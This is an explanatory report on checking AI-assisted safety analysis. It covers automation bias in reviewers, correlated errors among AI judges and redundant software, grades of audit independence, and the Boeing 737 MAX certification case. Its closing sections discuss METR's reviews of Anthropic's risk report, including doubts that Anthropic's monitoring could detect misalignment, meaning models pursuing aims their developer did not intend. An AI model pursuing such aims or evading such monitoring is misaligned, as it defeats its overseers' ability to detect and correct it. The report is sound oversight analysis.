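Many companies regard a competent engineer's review as enough. Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* describes a tool for automotive hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and says that engineers review its suggestions, "ensuring that the final HARA is accurate and comprehensive". itemis, a software vendor, advises companies to look at their process before qualifying a tool under ISO 26262, because later checks or reviews are often sufficient.

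Some evidence supports this confidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias involved experts doing work like their own, and the few studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker effects. Military training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI.

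But expertise does not always protect people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A safety engineer can also expect a decent tool to give a run of good answers followed by occasional bad ones.

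A stronger argument for combining people and AI is that each catches things the other overlooks. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues against dismissing an AI as unsafe for identifying fewer than 70 per cent of laboratory hazards. As with the 100 defective requirements described earlier, the gain depends on the person's misses being unrelated to the AI's. If they are, a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that finds 70 per cent would together find 94 per cent. The same AI would raise the total to 85 per cent for a tired person on a night shift who finds only half. The trial with American doctors gives some support. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's answer, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw it and fell in 8 per cent.

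Radpour and Siddique use nearly the same arithmetic. If an AI draft did not affect the reviewer, all four of Siddique's factors would equal 1 and the AI-first arrangement would find 95 per cent of issues instead of 68. So they disagree mainly about how much of their own ability people keep after seeing the AI's list. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the AI and recommends using it as an additional check rather than as a replacement for human judgement. A project that follows this advice would have its engineers do a full analysis and then use the AI to look for gaps, much like Siddique's human-first arrangement, but it would not get the time saving that makes AI drafts attractive.

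The evidence therefore supports human review as a safeguard mainly against errors that appear in the draft, and much less against omissions.

### Qualifying the workflow as well as the tool

Siddique argues that companies should qualify the whole workflow, not just the AI tool. Under the existing rules and the annex on AI tools in the draft of TS 22440, an output is either correct or incorrect, and qualification depends on whether people would catch the errors. An AI's hazard list can be incomplete even when every entry is correct. The tool hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, but its list still makes the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing. The rules are also written for workflows in which AI generates and people review, although the same tool can improve or worsen the analysis depending on how they divide the work.

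This criticism is only partly fair to ISO 26262, which already rates a tool as part of a particular process. The remaining gap is that a manufacturer claiming high confidence in error detection normally treats its reviewers' skill as fixed, when the tool's output may reduce it. If reviewers caught 70 per cent of missing requirements before the company used AI, that figure is weak evidence of how many they will catch with an AI draft in front of them, so the company has to measure their performance under the new conditions.

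To do this for the robot cell, a company could take an older machine whose hazards it knows well and give two groups of engineers a description of it. One group would start from the AI's draft, and the other would write its own list first. The company would then count how many of the known hazards each group found. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind with safety engineers. The result would apply only to the model the engineers used, so the tool would still need version control and testing.

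A similar proposal from the pharmaceutical industry, *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), sets out a method for validating AI agents in drug development. The method is to rate the risk of a use before counting any reduction from human review, then specify the review as a control and validate it along with the rest of the workflow.

For independent assessors, Siddique proposes three questions:

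- Which working arrangement did the team use for each part of the analysis?
- If the AI went first, is there evidence that it is good enough for that arrangement to do no harm?
- Where did the safety claims come from, and did people do more than edit the AI's text?

An assessor can answer the first and third questions from records. The second is much harder because it requires knowing what share of all hazards the AI finds, which nobody can measure exactly for a new system, and how the draft affects the reviewers, which few companies will have measured. An assessor should also avoid using the printed threshold of 0.74. Without good evidence, the practical choice is to ask the team for an analysis that people did before they saw the AI's.

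### Telling a real review from a nominal one

A hazard list from a team that thought hard about the machine can look identical to an AI draft that another team accepted in ten minutes, and approval records don't show which is which. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a record of a person accepting something does not establish that it is correct. The experiments relied on better records than these, and a project can keep most of them.

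| Record | What an assessor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' own list, saved before they open the AI's | Which hazards people found, and which the AI added | A team can write a short token list to satisfy the rule |
| The origin and history of every entry | What people added, changed or rejected, and why | Few changes may mean a careless review or a good draft |
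| The parts of the system that reviewers commented on | Whether they looked beyond the places the AI mentioned | Reviewers may read a section carefully and have nothing to say |
| Results from planted errors and omissions | What share the reviewers catch | Natural errors may be harder to find |
| The AI's version, instructions and inputs | Whether it saw the engineers' list before producing its own | It shows nothing about how carefully people worked |

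The first record is the most useful because it also lets an assessor look for hazards that are in the engineers' list but not the final one. Suppose an engineer listed the flying part, but the AI didn't, and the merged analysis omits it. There may be a good reason, such as a gripper that locks mechanically. If the file contains no reason, the engineer may have deferred to the AI.

For numerical judgements, Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure called the weight of advice:

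weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The weight an engineer gives to an AI's advice is how far they move from their first answer toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If they first allow 0.3 seconds for a stop, see the AI's 0.5 and settle on 0.45, the weight is 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the engineer ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its answer. Studies of advice in general find an average of about 0.3. A team whose average is close to 1 may be copying the AI, or its tool may usually be right, so the assessor should look separately at cases where the AI was wrong. The weight can't be calculated when the first answer already matches the AI's.

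Time logs are weaker evidence. They can show that an engineer approved 200 requirements in five minutes, but they also count time when a document is open and nobody is reading it. In the code-review experiment, developers with and without an AI draft did not differ significantly in the time they took, although they examined the code differently.

Review software can encourage nominal reviews when an engineer can accept a hazard rating with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort and give the assessor something to read, though engineers could have a language model write the reasons.

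Some tools are designed to counter the effect by inviting disagreement. The hazard-analysis tool from Tetteh and colleagues is instructed to ask the engineer, after each major section, what to add, remove or explain further, and to state that it may have missed hazards in particular areas. The engineer's answers would be a useful record. But the engineer sees the questions only after reading the list, when anchoring may already have happened.

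A planted omission tests for this weakness. Before the review, someone outside the team removes a known hazard, such as the flying part, from the AI's draft and records the change. If the reviewers put the hazard back, the assessor has some evidence that they looked beyond the draft. If they approve the list without it, the project has to restore it and find out what else they missed.

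## Why a second AI system may not be an independent check

A company worried about what its reviewers miss could run a second AI tool over the same work. This takes minutes and needs no extra engineers, but it helps only if the second tool finds what the first tool and the reviewers overlooked. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate checks fail for the same reason. For example, two language models might both leave the flying part off the robot cell's hazard list because most of what they learned about robot accidents concerned collisions.

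Engineers dealt with this problem in redundant software and hardware long before language models existed. Their methods give a way to estimate how much protection a second AI check adds.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on one input in a million.

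Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

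Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They failed together in 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The shared faults occurred at both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. Some came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote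 a version that shared several faults with others.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton later partially replicated the experiment with a different problem and also found that versions did not fail independently. Neither result makes redundancy useless, but Knight and Leveson concluded that redundant software may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

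### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

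P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the excess. The excess is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely realistic.

The same reasoning applies to checking. In the earlier example of 100 defective requirements, an AI tool missed 20 per cent and a person missed 30 per cent. Suppose a second AI tool that also misses 30 per cent replaces the person, and that half of the defects are easy to find and half are hard.

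| Defects | First tool misses | Second tool misses | Defects both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 5% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 50 hard | 35% | 50% | 8.75 |
| All 100 | 20% | 30% | 9 |

If all defects were equally hard, both tools would miss 6. They miss 9 here, although neither tool influences the other.

The difference can be much larger when the target failure rate is very low. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. They calculated that bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 5 versions if the versions failed independently, but 17 under the spread of difficulty that they assumed. They chose that spread for illustration because they had no data on the real one. They also showed that adding versions can make matters worse, because a larger vote is more likely to produce the wrong answer on an input that more than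 half of all programmers would get wrong.

Different methods can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller extended this theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that programs developed with deliberately different methods are less likely to fail together. In the table, suppose the 50 defects that are hard for the first tool are easy for the second, and vice versa. Only 3 defects would then escape both tools, fewer than independence predicts. A project should therefore choose a second check with different weaknesses from the first, which a different supplier does not guarantee.

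For redundant hardware, engineers often use a simpler measure called the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Suppose two shutdown valves each fail on 1 per cent of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If β is 5 per cent, both fail on about 6 in 10,000, and if it is 12 per cent, about 13.

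IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β, but estimates can be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11 to 20 per cent for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in a 2013 industry handbook. The value for shutdown valves, for instance, rose from 5 to 12 per cent. Engineers had underestimated common causes even in equipment they had used for decades. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates for AI checkers, which have no comparable field data.

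### What correlation does to the 100 defects

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply these ideas to audits of AI systems, including audits that AI systems carry out. If the two parties miss a fault with probabilities pA and pB, then:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two parties' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and rises as the parties more often miss the same faults.

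For the two tools in the example, pA is 0.2 and pB is 0.3. The first term is 0.06 and the square root is about 0.183, so a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.133.

| Correlation (ρ) | Defects both tools miss, out of 100 | Defects the second tool adds to the first tool's 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.2 | About 10 | About 10 |
| 0.4 | About 13 | About 7 |
| 0.6 | About 17 | About 3 |
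| 0.76 | 20 | 0 |

The correlation cannot exceed about 0.76 with these miss rates, because the tools can't both miss more than the 20 defects that the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.4, the second tool is still useful, but it finds only about half as many of those 20 defects as it would if the tools' misses were independent.

Adding more tools of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose n reviewers each miss a defect with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ. Each reviewer's result, scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the average result is:

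p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent reviewers, it would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally steady:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Nine AI judges worth two votes

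*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

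The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent models was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With five models it would be about 2.0, and adding more similar models would never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was also weak evidence that an answer was right, since about 9 per cent of the 319 unanimous answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

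Changing the instructions did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried established methods of weighting the votes, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights. The stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real vote and the independent prediction.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because people often disagreed about how to label the sentences. At least 80 per cent of them chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes on those 179 pairs, and 2.0 on a separate task with fixed correct answers, which was to pick the better of two responses. Neither task is much like looking for missing hazards, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ in open-ended work such as code review.

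The effective number also doesn't give the chance that every reviewer misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with nine reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults and have a pairwise correlation of about 0.44. If the difficulty of faults varies smoothly, all nine miss the same 0.9 per cent of faults, approximately. If no reviewer can find certain faults, the figure could be as high as 4.6 per cent. The pairwise correlation is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them. For nine independent reviewers, the figure would be one in a billion.

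### Does a different vendor help?

Evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another developer reduces shared errors. In Kohli's study, models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect, with substantially higher correlations among models that have the same developer or base architecture. It also found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

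Results from newer models are consistent with that second finding. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 choices between a better and a worse answer. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison on the same choices, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

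Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of their combined vote only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 per cent of the time. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time on their own, and a tool can have a low correlation with the others because it makes many unrelated mistakes. A company that chose tools only to maximise the effective number could therefore end up with a worse check.

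Even a different type of AI may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge, made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the reference scores.

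### Three grades of independence

Using a different model does little to make an audit independent if the company under review can pressure the auditor or change the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate questions. They call the shared technical components the "substrate".

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
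|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system, which writes its own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, supplier and tools differ | A provider that fabricates records before signing them |
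| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this weakest-link rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to find only one weakness. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a 0 overall if it runs the audited company's own model on the system's own account of what it did.

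If a supplier won't disclose what its model is built on, the second grade cannot exceed 1. This would affect many commercial tools. The independence grades in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 correspond only to the first question, so an audit that meets the strictest grade could still get a 0 on the second question.

### A duplicate invoice and an altered log

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an AI agent that checks invoices against purchase orders and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. In one scenario, the agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. A second agent built on the same model will probably miss it too, but a fixed rule that matches every invoice to an order and a receipt catches it.

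In another scenario, an operator rewrites the agent's log to hide an exception. If the rewrite leaves no trace, an auditor who sees only the log cannot detect it, whatever model the auditor uses. A tamper-evident log helps because any later change makes a mathematical check fail.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how often different audits would detect and report each fault after the agent had missed it. The grades in the table are in the order control, shared components and evidence.

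| Audit | Grades | Overall | Duplicate invoice | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Outside firm, another supplier's model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90% |
| Internal team, several suppliers' models plus fixed rules, logs from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
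| Regulator's auditor, several suppliers' models plus fixed rules, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, not from measurements of real audits. They assumed that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults and that 90 per cent of those misses come from common causes. A second agent would then catch only 9.9 per cent of the faults the first one missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds, which reduces the figure to 5.9 per cent. Other plausible values for the share of misses with common causes and for the reporting rate give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

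The zeros for the altered log follow from the model's rule that nobody can detect a rewritten log without evidence of tampering, so they don't depend on those values. That rule is reasonable when the log is the only record, but an auditor who also has the original invoices might find the discrepancy.

The calculation also exposes a weakness in the weakest-link rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander considered two other faults besides the invoice and the log. The internal team, with an overall grade of 1, detects at least 51.6 per cent of each of the four faults, while the outside firm, with a grade of 2, detects only 45.8 per cent of the fault it is worst at finding. The overall grade ranks them in the wrong order because a strong result on one question can make up for a weaker one on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Their calculation leaves out the cost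 of false alarms, so more checking always appears better.

Suppose someone changes a robot cell's recorded stopping time from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds before the file reaches the assessor. Nine AI tools could read the altered file and all mark the test as passed. To find the change, the assessor would need the original sensor record or a repeat of the test.

### People and fixed rules as the other check

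People also share blind spots, as the 27 programs showed. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence tasks in the study, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine AI models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable. It probably overstates the independence of safety engineers, because colleagues who trained on the same standards and worked on the same machines are likely to share more blind spots than a crowd of annotators.

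A person and an AI tool may also find the same defects hard to detect. If the person reads the tool's draft first, anchoring increases the overlap in what they miss.

A deterministic check has no training in common with the AI system it checks, but it covers only the rules that someone has stated. A script that rejects any recorded stop longer than 0.3 seconds will never find the hazard of a flying part. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a deterministic test can be independent of an AI model and still be irrelevant to whether anyone authorised the model's action.

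Fixed rules can also fail along with the system they check. If the person who wrote the checking script and the person who configured the robot both used the same wrong limit, the script will approve a dangerous stop. Incomplete data cause similar problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit, and the digital fingerprint it calculated was correct only for the part it had read.

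A correlated check can still be worth running, but the safety case should not present agreement between the two tools as agreement between independent reviewers.

### What published designs disclose

An assessor may struggle to find out how independent an AI checker is. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. They recorded whether each one made clear that the part checking the agent's work was separate from the part doing it, or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically count as independent.

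| Is the checker's independence visible? | Documents |
|---|---|
| Clearly | 4 |
| Partly | 36 |
| Unclear | 20 |
| Absent | 2 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

By comparison, 40 of the documents clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described logs or other records of its actions. The review covers only what developers published, so some of these systems may have undisclosed independent checks. The result is better evidence that developers disclose too little about such checks than that their systems lack them. Shi and DiFranzo also chose the documents for their detail instead of sampling at random, and one person did most of the classification.

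Shi and DiFranzo recommend that developers state who or what does the checking, what evidence it receives, how that differs from the evidence the agent used, and what happens when a check fails. An assessor could ask a project for the same information about its review tools. If one model wrote the robot cell's hazard list and another reviewed only a summary by the first, the assessor would learn that the second model's evidence came from the model it was checking, even if the two models came from different companies.

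### Measuring the overlap

Running both tools separately on the same known defects gives the most direct evidence of whether they are independent. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

Suppose a company plants 100 defects. One tool misses 20, the other misses 30, and 13 of those misses are shared. Rearranging the formula gives a correlation of (0.13 − 0.06) / 0.183, or about 0.38. Independent tools with these miss rates would share 13 or more misses only about once in 3,000 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test with 10 defects would provide very little evidence. If the tools missed 2 and 3 of them and shared one miss, the result would be consistent with either independence or a strong correlation.

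The company should count omissions separately from visible errors, since tools that catch different wrong numbers may still overlook the same missing hazard. It should also repeat the test after a model update, which can change the overlap in what the tools miss even if each tool's miss rate stays the same. With three or more tools, it needs to count the defects that all of them miss, because that number can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs of tools.

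## Arguments for and against assessors outside the developer's control

A trial with planted defects can show how much two checks overlap, but finding a real defect helps only if someone acts on it. If an assessor rejects the nine-frame argument, the robot cell's maker misses a delivery date and may lose a customer. The maker therefore has reasons to look for a more agreeable assessor or to overrule this one, and rules on independence exist largely to prevent both.

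### Four arguments for independence

People judge evidence less critically when it supports the answer they want. A project manager whose bonus depends on the delivery date will more easily believe that the network's misses in consecutive frames are unrelated. An assessor with no stake in the date is more likely to ask for another test. This is a reason to separate assessors from the developer in pay, promotion and management, but not a reason to require that they be human. An AI tool has no bonus, but whoever picks the tool, writes its instructions and decides which results to keep may have one, so the tool helps only if an outside body controls all of those decisions.

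Independence also brings a fresh view of the evidence. Engineers who have worked on a design for a year stop noticing some of their own assumptions, while a newcomer may ask about the hazard of flying parts because nobody has told them the assessment is about collisions. The assessor only needs to have taken no part in the work to provide this benefit, so a colleague from another team may be enough. An AI tool can also provide some of this benefit, but not for errors it shares with whatever did the original work.

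If the developer can overrule an assessor who withholds approval, the assessor is only an adviser. The power to withhold approval has to come from a law, a contract or a company rule, and it has little effect if the developer can replace the person who holds it. Software could exercise part of this power, for instance by blocking a release until it passes an outside body's tests. But someone still has to rule on exceptions, and accreditation rules currently leave certification decisions to people.

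Accountability is the only one of the four arguments that requires a human, or an organisation run by people. A court can ask a named assessor why they accepted the nine-frame argument, and a regulator can bar them from accepting another. Nobody can usefully do either to a language model. But accountability requires the least separation from the developer, because the developer's own chief engineer can also sign a document and answer for it. An AI tool can contribute to accountability only by keeping a good record of what the person knew when they signed.

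### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software assessed by humans, so the case is relevant to assessors' independence from the developer rather than to automation.

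The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make certification findings on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. According to a 2020 report from the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

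The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew the aircraft but were not independent of its developer. In a 2016 company survey, cited in a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, 39 per cent of the responding employees in this role had perceived undue pressure. Boeing's safety analysis relied on the assumption that pilots would respond to a wrong MCAS command within about four seconds. The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

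The FAA was separate from Boeing but did not know enough about MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Being outside the company did not always ensure independent judgment either, since the House committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

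Inquiries differed on whether delegation was to blame. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was appropriate and effective. Accident rates had also fallen for decades while the system was in use, and nobody can prove that a fully informed FAA engineer would have rejected MCAS.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a law passed in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA also has to validate assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay. The FAA also took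 over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

An AI reviewer inside Boeing that flagged the ten-second reaction would probably not have fixed the problem, because several people at the company already knew about the reaction.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No regulator certifies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Developers write their own risk assessments, and some invite outsiders to review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the report and separately measured how much Anthropic's progress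 had sped up.

For the misalignment part, METR's staff saw only the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

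An assessor might similarly accept the robot cell because the arm is too weak to injure anyone, while finding the case for the cameras inadequate. That acceptance would no longer hold with a stronger arm. In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report, but not that the evidence in the report established it.

METR had far more access for the work it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not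 have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

This access changed what METR could say about the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

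They also thought the report had understated the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could point out that it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

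Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to reveal this and to describe how far its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, but the public must still rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

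METR is only partly independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains, but it needs the companies' permission to see anything. Anthropic also gave it free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage, and METR used most of them for data analysis. METR therefore probably analysed Anthropic's data with Anthropic's models, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades count this kind of shared component against an audit. The risk report itself includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review is even less independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

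Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing social ties between METR's staff and AI company employees, which METR discloses, as well as METR's small staff and its lack of any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about authority, because METR had no power to withhold approval or stop a release. But despite the social ties, METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. METR provided a fresh view and some protection against bad incentives.

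### Three proposals for frontier AI

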